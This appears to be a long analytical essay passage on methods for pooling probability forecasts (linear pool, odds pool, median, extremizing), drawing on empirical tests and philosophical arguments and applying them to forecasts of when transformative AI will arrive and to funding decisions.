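Lower is better on both the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared gap between probability and outcome, so a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The extremized odds pool did best in the most often cited comparison, a 2014 test by Satopää and colleagues on 69 geopolitical events. Even without extremizing, the odds pool beat both the linear pool and the median. But 69 events are few for ranking several rules and fitting an extremizing power.

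In a larger test, an analyst who writes as Simon M scored several pooling rules on 856 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The Brier scores were 0.116 for the odds pool, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the linear pool. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, adapted Simon M's script for 899 questions and got the same three scores. The table shows Sevilla's results, which use Metaculus's recency weights except where marked.

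| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Odds pool, extremized with a power of 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Odds pool, no recency weights | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Linear pool, no recency weights | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| 36% on every question | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The gaps between the rules are small. Always forecasting 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", gives a Brier score of 0.230. The linear pool cuts that by 47% and the odds pool by 50%. By log score, the odds pool gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 69%, and the linear pool 68%. Recency weighting improved the Brier score by about 0.015, more than twice the difference between the two pools. On the latest 330 questions in Simon M's data, the odds pool scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the linear pool 0.094.

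The gaps are small partly because the rules nearly agree unless someone gives an extreme answer. Between about 20% and 80%, log odds rise almost in a straight line with probability, so averaging them is much like averaging the probabilities. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the linear pool gives 45% and the odds pool 44.5%; for 5% and 20%, they give 12.5% and 10.3%. Larger gaps are possible without extreme answers (5% and 75% give 40% and 28%), but they are less common in groups of any size. In 1978, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions. Their probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, and the two rules scored about the same.

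The Metaculus test also left out the forecasts that matter most for the far tail. Simon M's script recorded every forecast as a whole percentage from 1% to 99%, which has the same effect as winsorizing. The test therefore included no forecast as extreme as the 0.0006% probability of arrival after 2050 that a fitted curve gave the newcomer to the three-forecaster panel. The odds pool's good score is evidence for averaging odds when forecasts are between 1% and 99%, but it provides little evidence about averaging the odds of fitted curves in 2100.

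### Extremizing on later questions

Simon M first tried extremizing with a power of 2.5. This improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Sevilla's power of 1.55 improved both scores, but he chose it after seeing the outcomes. He also tried Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical factor, which needs no fitting and did equally well. Using a baseline of 36% instead of 50% improved the Brier score to 0.106, but forecasters would not have known that baseline in advance.

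The gains from extremizing seem to have faded on later questions. Simon M reported that, by Metaculus's own measure, the crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. When he chose each power using only the previous 100 questions, as a real forecaster would have to, the result was almost indistinguishable from the plain odds pool over the last 200 or so questions. The evidence is mixed, though, because Sevilla found that a fixed power of 1.5 still helped on the latest 330 questions. Extremizing helps when a crowd is underconfident, so an analyst who uses it has to know that the crowd will remain underconfident.

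### Newer tests with people and language models

The ranking of the rules also varies between datasets. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested many rules on three sets of probability forecasts. The rules were mainly linear pools that gave more weight to people who showed signs of good judgment, such as sound reasoning or a willingness to change their minds. Most had very similar accuracy and calibration, and most beat both the plain average and the median. This fits the Metaculus result that choosing the weights well can improve forecasts more than changing the formula.

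In forecasting-tournament data with 30 forecasts per question, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean, and attributed this to the median's lower sensitivity to outliers. An outlier on a yes-or-no question may well be a mistake, but the late forecasters in a timeline survey can be a sizable minority who really disagree with the rest.

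One test that used language models as forecasters strongly favored the linear pool. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined models in pairs, with weights learned from earlier questions, and scored the pairs on 779 new questions. In one group of nine models, the linear pool beat the odds pool for all 28 pairs tested. The Brier scores differed by 0.018 to 0.038, at least three times the gap on Metaculus. This shows that the usual ranking can reverse, but the paper presents this group as a case study of linear pooling's success, so the result can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

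Some tests count only how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50%, which can completely hide the differences between pooling rules. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, two sources give 30% and 80%. The linear pool gives 55%, the odds pool gives 57%, and multiplying the odds gives 63%, so such a test would count all three as the same "yes".

### Growth, inflation and expert judgment

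Most tests on full distributions compare the linear pool with quantile averaging, which is date averaging applied to any quantity. The two best-known results conflict.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compared quantile averaging with the linear pool on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The second result is surprising because quantile averaging always gives the narrower distribution, but the paper explains that the distribution's shape can still make it the better forecast.

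Cooke compared the rules using 49 studies involving 530 experts. The experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields, including 580 whose true values the analysts knew. He tested each forecast by calculating how likely the observed pattern of hits and misses would be if the stated probabilities were right. A forecast fails at the 5% level if that chance is below 5%.

| | Quantile averaging | Linear pool, equal weights | Linear pool, weighted by past performance |
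|---|---|---|---|
| Studies failed at the 5% level | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Studies failed at the 0.1% level | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Average informativeness (higher means narrower) | 1.03 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

In a study of oil with six experts and 20 test quantities, the equally weighted linear pool passed easily with a score of 88%, while quantile averaging of the same answers scored about one in 4.5 billion. Quantile averaging also did worse at the center of the distribution, where its medians were typically off by 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the linear pool's medians.

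The test is much better at detecting forecasts that are too narrow than forecasts that are too wide. Each of Cooke's studies had 7 to 21 test quantities. If a pool's 90% ranges are exactly right, they will contain all ten of ten true values 35% of the time, so a pool with far wider ranges could also pass. The linear pool's 47 passes are therefore good evidence that it was seldom badly overconfident, but they don't rule out that its ranges were too wide.

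The two results probably differ because the forecasters disagreed for different reasons. Economists who forecast growth and inflation use much the same statistics and regularly see how their forecasts turn out, so many of their differences may be noise, which averaging the quantiles cancels. In the two studies that Cooke examines most closely, some experts' ranges didn't overlap. When confident experts contradict one another, some of them must be wrong, but quantile averaging doesn't widen the pooled range to reflect the distance between their forecasts. Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between the rules based on why the forecasters disagree.

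Cooke's data include a GDP study in which quantile averaging failed even at the 0.1% level, so subject matter isn't the whole explanation. He also found that the number of experts and their confidence were poor predictors of when quantile averaging would fail. Timeline forecasters seem more like Cooke's experts than like the economists, because they get no regular feedback on arrival dates and some of them disagree by decades about the median.

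### Tests that look at the tail

Yu and colleagues compared the pooling rules on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths one to four weeks ahead, for the United States as a whole, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. They scored the forecasts at 23 probability levels from 1% to 99%. Quantile averaging scored 12.5% better than the linear pool for the national total but 4.5% worse on average across all 52 series. For the national total, its advantage grew from 6.7% one week ahead to 16.4% four weeks ahead.

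The best method for the tails also varied by state. In the first half of the data, quantile averaging was more accurate than the linear pool at both ends of the distribution in Utah, but less accurate at both ends in Arkansas. Radial averaging, with settings learned from months of past death data, scored 4.0% better than the linear pool overall.

*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) scores forecasts of the tail directly. Value-at-Risk is a loss that an investor should exceed only with some small, fixed probability, and expected shortfall is the average loss when it is exceeded. Across six stock indices, averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) was among the best methods, along with a kind of trimmed mean and pools weighted by past performance. Performance-weighted pools of 6 or 14 forecasts were the most accurate. This is encouraging for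 the linear pool, but AI forecasters have far fewer past outcomes to learn from than market forecasters do.

Weather forecasts of the first hard freeze of autumn are the closest match in form to AI timelines, because both give the probability that an event will have happened by each date. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) simulated two calibrated sources that each had information the other lacked, and averaged the Brier score over all dates. When the sources were about equally informative, every pooling method tested beat the better source, although the linear pool's distribution was too wide, as Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem implies.

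Under the simulation's settings, with equal weights and perfectly fitted curves, the linear pool would put the last 10% of its probability on a period in which only about 5% of freezes would come. More flexible methods, including the beta-transformed linear pool, corrected this excess width when they had 1,000 past years to learn from, but with 20 years they overcorrected and became too narrow. An analyst of AI timelines has no past arrivals to learn from, so trying to correct the width could easily make the forecast worse.

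### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Two recent evaluations cover AI questions, but both score the median without comparing it with other pooling methods. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reviews the first 38 resolved questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts, but there was no strong evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating past trends.

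The participants underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Averaging these probabilities gives about 5.5%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.5%. Nearly everyone had made the same mistake, so changing the pooling rule would hardly have helped.

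In the survey of 2025 forecasts described earlier, participants' median forecasts were very close on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two more, according to Epoch AI. Participants underestimated the best score on a cybersecurity benchmark, expecting 62% when it was 82%. They also expected three AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. However, they overestimated public concern about AI. These results cover only the center of a crowd's forecast one year ahead, so they don't test its view of how long a slow path to transformative AI might take.

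### From short questions to decades

The tests cover weeks, months or at most a few years, and the reasons for error may change over decades. The *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* looked at projections 3 to 12 months ahead. In half of the 14 public rounds, unanticipated new variants overturned the projections' assumptions, after an average of 22 weeks. The evaluation left out the weeks after such surprises when measuring the models' calibration. Forecasters can't leave surprises out of an AI timeline, because a war, a regulatory halt or a research dead end may be what delays arrival past 2050.

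Good scores on short-range questions don't show whose long-range views to trust either. In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on resolved questions and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but describes extending performance weights to long-range questions as an open problem.

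Distinguishing between small probabilities also improves the usual scores only slightly. For the three-forecaster panel, the linear pool gives a 16.7% probability of arrival after 2100, and the odds pool gives 2.4%.

| Score on the question "after 2100?" | Linear pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if AI arrives by 2100 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Log score if AI arrives by 2100 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
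| Log score if it doesn't | 1.79 | 3.73 |

If the milestone arrives by 2100, the odds pool will score better, but that would be weak evidence that 2.4% was the right probability for a later arrival. The linear pool gave arrival by 2100 a probability of 83.3% and the odds pool gave it 97.6%, so the result would favor the odds pool by only 1.17 to 1. Settling the question would take many similar, independent milestones. With 100 of them, an analyst could check whether about 17 or about 2 arrived late.

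If AI hasn't arrived by 2100, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 2.4% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95, and one who gave it a 0.0024% chance gets 1.00. Their log scores differ much more, at 3.7 and 10.6. A pooling rule can therefore do well on average Brier scores while giving very poor probabilities for rare late outcomes.

### Whether individual forecasters are overconfident

The most relevant evidence on the probability of late arrival is about whether individual forecasters' distributions are too narrow, not about how the pooling rules rank. The linear pool's extra width corrects for distributions that are too narrow, but it exaggerates the tails if they are about right.

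A simple model shows how much overconfidence it takes to reverse the verdict. Suppose many forecasters give bell curves of equal width. Let $s$ be the spread they state as a share of the spread of their actual errors, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. With actual errors scaled to a variance of 1, the linear pool has a variance of $s^2 + 1 - \rho$, which is the forecasters' stated uncertainty plus their disagreement. Averaging cancels the errors they don't share, so the variance of the pooled center's error is only $\rho$. The pool's spread as a share of what it should be is therefore

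$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

For date averaging, it is $s/\sqrt{\rho}$, and the density log pool gives the same curve in this example. The table uses an error correlation of 0.8, assuming that forecasters share most of their mistakes.

| Forecasters' stated spread, as a share of what it should be | Linear pool | Date averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 122% | 112% |
| 80% | 102% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 56% |
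| 27% | 58% | 30% |

If the forecasters are calibrated, the linear pool and date averaging are both too wide, but date averaging is closer to the right width. If each forecaster's curve is 20% too narrow, the linear pool's width is almost exactly right. If the curves are narrower still, both pools are too narrow, but the linear pool is closer to the right width.

Evidence from other fields suggests that overconfidence is common and often severe. Only 140 of Cooke's 530 experts, or 26%, passed his accuracy test at the 5% level. In the Covid projections, the typical model's 95% interval for new cases contained the actual number only 40% of the time. If the errors followed a bell curve, the stated spread was about 27% of what it should have been, as in the last row of the table. The hub's trimmed linear pool scored better than both the untrimmed linear pool and a median version of quantile averaging.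 It raised coverage to 79%, but its intervals were still too narrow.

The odds pool succeeded on Metaculus because the crowd's probabilities there were too close to 50%, especially before 2020, so giving more weight to confident forecasts improved them. Timelines are more like the quantities in Cooke's studies and the Covid projections, because forecasters have to judge a wide range of possible values and get little feedback. The linear pool's extra width is therefore more likely to help than to harm, although no test has measured how overconfident AI forecasters are about arrival dates decades away.

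The tournament's AI results also show overconfidence, but overconfidence alone doesn't justify more probability after 2050. The forecasters were too sure that AI progress would be slow, and it came sooner than they expected. On climate technology, they were too optimistic. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. A wider pooled distribution allows for mistakes in both directions, but an analyst who expects AI forecasters to keep underestimating progress should also move the whole curve earlier, which no pooling rule does automatically.

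## Arguments over which pool to use for late arrival

Accuracy tests on other questions can't settle which pooling rule gives the right probability of arrival after 2050. People therefore defend a rule by appealing to the forecast's purpose or to the reasons forecasters disagree.

Suppose a project costs 3 and returns 10 if AI arrives after 2050 or never, and nothing if it arrives sooner. It could be a long research program that earlier AI would make obsolete. A funder maximizing expected value should pay for it if the probability of late arrival is above 30%. For the three-forecaster panel, whether the probability is above 30% depends on the pooling rule.

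| Rule | Probability after 2050 | Expected return | Worth a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date averaging | 57.5% | 5.75 | Yes |
| Linear pool | 39.3% | 3.93 | Yes |
| Odds pool | 35.1% | 3.51 | Yes |
| Median curve | 30.1% | 3.01 | Barely |
| Density log pool | 27.8% | 2.78 | No |
| Odds pool, extremized with $d = 1.73$ | 25.7% | 2.57 | No |

The gap is proportionally larger for a project that returns 10 only if AI arrives after 2100. Spending up to 1.67 on it would be justified under the linear pool, but only up to 0.24 under the odds pool.

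### Expected value and the linear pool

The usual argument for the linear pool in decisions is that it gives the average of what the forecasters themselves expect from the project. Let $V(t)$ be the payoff if AI arrives after $t$ years, and $f_i$ forecaster $i$'s probability density. Then

$$E_{\text{pool}}[V] = \int V(t) \sum_i w_i f_i(t)\,dt$$

$$= \sum_i w_i \int V(t) f_i(t)\,dt = \sum_i w_i\,E_i[V]$$

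("Never" only adds one more term to each sum.) The panelists' expected returns from the project are 0.9, 3.0 and 7.9, which average 3.9, as in the table.

This identity doesn't show that the funder should act on the average. Someone who trusts the odds pool can multiply its 35.1% by 10 just as consistently. The argument also needs the premise that the average of the forecasters' valuations is the right guide. One reason to accept that premise is the belief that one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. Elkin and Pettigrew give another reason, that a group's forecast shouldn't go against a preference everyone in the group shares. The linear pool always meets this condition, because if every forecaster's probabilities give one option a higher expected value than another, any average of those probabilities does too. They cite a theorem of Philippe Mongin's that no other rule for producing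 a single set of probabilities can guarantee this.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance of arrival after 2050. One puts 49% on 2051–2100 and 1% on later dates, and the other reverses these figures. Both expect the project to return 5, so both would fund it. Taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each of the three periods and rescaling to 100% gives a 21.9% chance of arrival after 2050, so a funder using this pool would reject the project.

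Applying the odds pool at 2050 gives 50% and avoids that mistake, but the method leads to others. Consider a venture that gains 4 if AI arrives by 2050, loses 10 if it arrives between 2051 and 2100, and gains 5 if it arrives later. The fast, middle and slow panelists all expect gains, of 2.74, 0.15 and 0.14 respectively, yet the odds pool's curve implies an expected loss of 0.56.

The guarantee depends on everyone valuing the outcomes the same way. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two friends, Jasper and Kamal, who are deciding whether to see a film that may be a nature documentary or a heist movie. Jasper likes documentaries, Kamal likes heists, and each thinks the film is probably the kind he likes. Each has an expected utility of 1 for seeing it, but if they average their probabilities, the expected utility is −1 for both. No pooling rule that gives a single probability can always avoid this.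 A funder can avoid the problem by taking only probabilities from the forecasters and supplying the payoffs itself.

The funder also has to average the forecasts at the right stage. Suppose the project is worthwhile only if AI is late and the research works. One forecaster gives each event an 80% chance, the other gives each 20%, and both consider the events independent. Their probabilities that both happen are 64% and 4%, which average 34%, so the project passes. Averaging the forecasts for each event first gives 50% for each, which multiply to 25%, so it fails. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a group that treats the results of both methods as fair betting odds can lose money for certain. The expected-value argument supports using 34%.

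### Ord's prize and Ord's institution

Toby Ord, whose essay recommended mixing three experts' timelines, defended the linear pool in an online exchange with Jaime Sevilla. In one of his examples, a person chooses between something worth 10 and a gamble on a prize worth 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10%, the other at 0.1%. The linear pool averages these to 5.05%, making the gamble worth about 25. Pooling the odds gives about 1%, making it worth about 5, so the person should turn it down. If the second expert said 0.0000001% instead, pooling the odds would still mean turning down the gamble even if the prize were worth 500,000. Ord thought this was crazy, since there may well be a 10% chance of winning.

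Alex Mennen similarly argues in *Average probabilities, not log odds* that if the stakes are high enough for small probabilities to matter, the most important possibility is that the expert with the higher probability has a good reason for it. Whether the other expert says one in ten thousand or one in a billion matters much less.

In Ord's other case, one expert puts an institution's yearly risk of failure at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a decision depends on how long the institution will last. Averaging the risks gives 5.05% and an expected life of about 20 years. Pooling the odds gives about 1% and 100 years, which Ord considered better. He thought it better still to work out the expected life under each estimate, 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those to get 505 years.

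These answers don't conflict with the case for the linear pool, because the 505 years is the mean of the linear pool of the two experts' full curves. The mistake is averaging the yearly risks, and it also changes the decision on the three-forecaster panel. Averaging the panelists' yearly risks and compounding the result gives a 28.3% chance of arrival after 2050, so the project fails. Averaging their probabilities of arrival after 2050 gives 39.3%, so it passes. "Average the probabilities" is therefore incomplete advice for a timeline, because it doesn't specify which probabilities. The expected-value argument supports averaging the probabilities of the outcomes that determine the payoff.

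Sevilla replied that the linear pool is right for forecasts from rival models, where at most one set of assumptions can be true, but that he would pool the odds when forecasters have already weighed everything they know, including one another's arguments. He thought Ord's prize example was persuasive only because it leads readers to imagine two rival models. He also called his own argument for pooling odds in the second case a poor one, and he was less sure of it after the exchange.

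The yearly-risk case troubled Sevilla more. He wanted a rule that gives the same result whether the analyst pools yearly risks or the curves they imply. Pooling odds does not meet this requirement, and he called the failure "a strong argument against the geometric mean". Pooling the panelists' yearly odds and compounding the results gives a 41.0% chance of arrival after 2050, compared with 35.1% from pooling their odds at 2050. Pooling the densities instead leads to the average hazard.

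The linear pool fails the same test, but Mennen argued that it should fail. Someone unsure which of several risk levels is right should lower their estimate of the risk as years pass without the event, and the linear pool's hazard falls in the same way. Someone who takes both the fast and the slow panelist seriously should therefore not expect the hazard to stay constant through 2100.

### When an extreme forecast deserves more weight

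Sevilla favors the odds pool mainly for its accuracy in tests, but he also argues that it responds to informed confidence. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a better-informed insider gives it 0.1%. The linear pool gives about 5%, and the odds pool gives 1.04%. If the insider lowers the estimate to 0.01%, the linear pool stays at about 5%, while the odds pool drops to 0.33%.

Mennen objected that calling one expert an insider decides the question in advance, since anyone who knows who the insider is should give that person more weight. Sevilla answered that the example works just as well with two equally calibrated experts. His argument depends on the premise that a forecast close to 0% or 100% reflects strong evidence.

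Whether an extreme forecast reflects special knowledge depends on the probability the forecaster started with. In Mennen's counterexample, two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is claiming to know something remarkable about that sequence, even though 10% is a more moderate number than the first expert's one in a million, which reflects no special knowledge.

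A commenter on the essay built a model in which the premise does hold. Calibrated forecasters start at a 50% probability and watch the same evidence arrive, but each stops watching at a random time. Those who watched longer have usually moved further from 50%, so extreme forecasts tend to be better informed. In simulations, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. Mennen later suggested, in the discussion of *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, that a starting point near 50% could explain why averaging log odds does well in practice.

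For late arrival, it is unclear what probability a forecaster started from. One who gives arrival after 2100 a 1% chance may have strong evidence against it, may never have considered it likely, or may trust a model too much. In Ord's example, one surveyor gives a building a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it a chance of one in ten trillion. Another participant replied that two competent experts would never disagree so wildly. Ord answered that scientists often calculate a probability of one in a trillion and report it without allowing for errors in the calculation. Timeline analysts do much the same when they take the probability for 2100 from a fitted curve.

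Sevilla also values consistent updating. However, only the density log pool, not the odds pool applied year by year, updates consistently on the evidence that AI hasn't arrived yet. The two pools lead to different decisions about the project, so a funder can't use consistent updating to justify accepting it based on the odds pool's 35.1%.

The same difficulty arises in Sevilla's answer to Mennen's example of three outcomes whose pooled probabilities add up to 97.5%. In *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, he traces the problem to merging two of the outcomes before pooling. Pooling all three together gives each a probability of one third. A commenter on Mennen's essay similarly suggested rescaling the three pooled probabilities to add up to 100%. Mennen objected that the probability of one outcome would then depend on which other questions the analyst happens to ask. Pooling all three outcomes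 together has the same drawback. On the panel, asking about 2100 as well as 2050 lowers the pooled probability of arrival after 2050 from 35.1% to 29.7%. That drop is enough to turn the project down, although no panelist has changed their mind about 2050.

### Two forecasts of 50% that add up to certainty

Ord also gave an example in which every averaging rule fails. A dealer gives one card each to A, B and C from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately report a 50% chance that C will win. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have reported 0%. So C has the king and is certain to win, but the mean, the odds pool and the median all give 50%.

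Suppose exactly one of three research approaches will lead to transformative AI, all three are equally likely, and only the third would take until after 2050. One forecaster has learned that the first approach fails, and another has learned that the second fails. Each gives late arrival a 50% chance, but their combined information makes it certain. If both had instead learned that the first approach fails, the pooled forecast should stay at 50%. An analyst who sees only the two forecasts can't tell which case applies.

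Because of cases like this, Neyman and Roughgarden needed a condition on the forecasters' information before any rule could guarantee an improvement. Sevilla later pointed out that the card game violates the weak-substitutes condition, which he thinks real forecasts usually satisfy. That makes the example less worrying in practice, but it doesn't show which rule is right. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* finds that means are "almost never" efficient when forecasters have different information. Extremizing is meant to correct this.

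### The median as a vote

For a yes-or-no decision like whether to do the project, following the median is the same as taking a majority vote of the forecasters, because the median is above 30% only if most of them put late arrival above 30%. On the panel, the middle and slow forecasters would vote for the project and the fast one would vote against it.

The argument for voting is that some answers contain errors. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors push an average toward 50%, because a forecast near 0% has more room to err upward than downward. The median doesn't have this problem. Suppose seven of ten forecasters give arrival after 2050 a 5% chance. The other three also believe 5%, but they misread "after" as "by" and answer 95%. The linear pool gives 32%, so the project passes because of three mistakes. The odds pool gives 23.5%,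 and the median gives 5%, which is what all ten believe.

The median also limits the effect of strategic answers. A fast panelist who wants to stop the project can't change the median by exaggerating. Exaggerating wouldn't stop the project under the linear pool either, because even an answer of 0% would lower the pooled probability only to 36.3%. Under the odds pool, the fast panelist could stop it just by answering below 4.7% instead of 9.1%. But the median gives the middle forecaster complete control, so a change in that person's answer from 30.1% to 29.9% reverses the decision.

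The objection to the median is that it discards a good minority argument along with the mistakes. If the three forecasters who said 95% had found a real obstacle to AI progress, the median would still be 5%. A commenter on Mennen's essay gives an example where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine base their estimate on the sequence's length and say about one in a hundred million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says one in ten.

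Sevilla advised removing poorly calibrated outliers if possible, and using the median only if the analyst can't identify them. This seems right for late arrival, because the forecasters in a survey who expect it are often numerous enough to matter and may have reasons worth reading.

### Why the late forecaster is late

The arguments so far support different pooling rules because they rest on different assumptions about why forecasters disagree. The analyst therefore has to ask why some people forecast late arrival.

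The slow panelist may hold a rival model of AI progress. As an example of when to average probabilities, Sevilla describes a person who estimates one timeline assuming that AI will come from systems like today's language models, and another assuming that it will come from emulated brains. The probability of late arrival is then the average of the probabilities under each model, weighted by the chance that each model is right. This is a linear pool whose weights reflect the funder's confidence in each model rather than the number of panelists who hold it. If the funder gives the slow panelist's model at least an 18% chance of being right and splits the remaining weight equally between the fast and middle panelists' models, the project is worth its cost.

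Sevilla also favored the mean when someone asked how to combine estimates of extinction risk from different curves fitted to the same data. He reasoned that if one curve dominates the mean, the uncertainty is mostly about a fat tail, and the priority should be to rule that tail out.

Late forecasters may instead have different evidence. If all three panelists started from even odds and their evidence is independent, the analyst should multiply their odds, which gives 13.7%, and the project clearly fails. If they share all their evidence and differ only because of random errors in judging it, averaging the odds is more reasonable, and the project passes. Most real groups are somewhere between these two cases.

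A third possibility is that the panelists are forecasting different milestones. The slow panelist may be thinking of robots that can do every physical job, while the project depends only on AI that can do research. In that case, the slow forecast doesn't belong in the pool, the average of the other two is 19.6%, and the project fails. If the project depends on the robots, only the slow panelist answered the right question, and the expected return is 7.9. The large gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts suggests that this kind of disagreement is common in surveys.

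Finally, the late answer may be careless, which supports removing it or taking the median.

One group can contain several of these causes, so an analyst can combine the rules. Suppose the fast and middle panelists share a model but judge the evidence differently, while the slow panelist has a rival model. Pooling the odds of the first two gives 17.2%. Averaging that with the slow panelist's 78.7% gives 47.9% if the two models get equal weight and 37.7% if the three panelists do, and the project passes in both cases.

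Rival models of AI progress seem the most likely reason that well-known forecasters who publish their reasoning disagree, since they can read one another's evidence and still differ by decades. That favors the linear pool for their late tails. With anonymous survey answers, the analyst usually can't tell why respondents disagree, and asking a few of those who gave the latest dates what they meant would help more than a better formula.

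### Treating the forecasts as evidence

A more ambitious approach is to stop averaging and treat each forecast as something the analyst has observed. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, consider this the correct method in principle. If $L$ is late arrival and $F$ is the set of forecasts, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(L \mid F)}{P(\text{not } L \mid F)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(F \mid L)}{P(F \mid \text{not } L)}$$

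In supra-Bayesianism, which statisticians developed in the 1960s and 1970s, the analyst starts with a probability that AI will arrive late, then estimates how likely the forecasts would be if it did and if it didn't. The method can account for overconfidence, shared evidence and forecasters who always predict late dates.

Easwaran and colleagues concede that full Bayesian updating on other people's forecasts demands too much of real people, who would need prior opinions about everything a forecaster might say. As a shortcut, they propose multiplying the forecasters' odds, a rule they call Upco. Two people who each say 30% would both move to 15.5%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) reports that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds another person's evidence to one's own. Upco therefore suits forecasters with separate evidence, but it counts shared evidence more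 than once.

In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) would combine the evidence behind the forecasts. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and Beatrice 3 in 10. Both give the next toss a 30% chance of heads, but Ahmed's estimate should move much less after a few more tosses. To combine their views, the analyst has to know how much evidence each has and how much of it overlaps.

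If the overlap is unknown, Babic and colleagues can still give limits. For two people with equal amounts of this kind of evidence and forecasts $p_1 < p_2$, the combined probability lies between

$$\frac{p_2}{2-p_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_1+p_2}{1+p_2}$$

The same limits apply when the forecasts are equal. If both are 30%, the range is 18% to 46%, so even agreement at the project's break-even point wouldn't settle the decision. Evidence about AI progress isn't a series of coin tosses, so the real range could be wider.

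Thinking of forecasts as evidence also reveals a problem with the linear pool. Suppose a funder would adopt either of two forecasts, $E_1$ or $E_2$, on hearing it alone, and would take a weighted average on hearing both. After hearing only $E_1$, the funder must expect the eventual average to equal $E_1$, or they should already have changed their mind. So they must expect $E_2$ to equal $E_1$ on average, and the same holds in reverse. Both conditions imply that $E_1E_2$, $E_1^2$ and $E_2^2$ have the same expected value, and therefore

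$$E\bigl[(E_1-E_2)^2\bigr] = 0$$

The funder must be certain that the forecasters will never disagree. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss this result and add that Snow Zhang has shown that many other pooling rules fail in the same way. The result doesn't count against someone whose reason for averaging is that only one forecaster has the right model, since that person wouldn't fully adopt either forecast alone.

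For AI timelines, nobody can estimate the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem from past cases, because there are no past arrivals. The analyst would have to judge how often forecasters like these give dates that are too early or too late, and how strongly their errors are correlated. But the funder needs only a rough estimate to decide on the project. A funder who starts with a 50% probability that AI arrives after 2050 should pay for the project unless these three forecasts are more than 2.3 times as likely if AI arrives by 2050 as if it arrives later. A funder who starts at 20% should pay only if the forecasts are at least 1.7 times as likely if AI arrives after 2050 as if it arrives by then.
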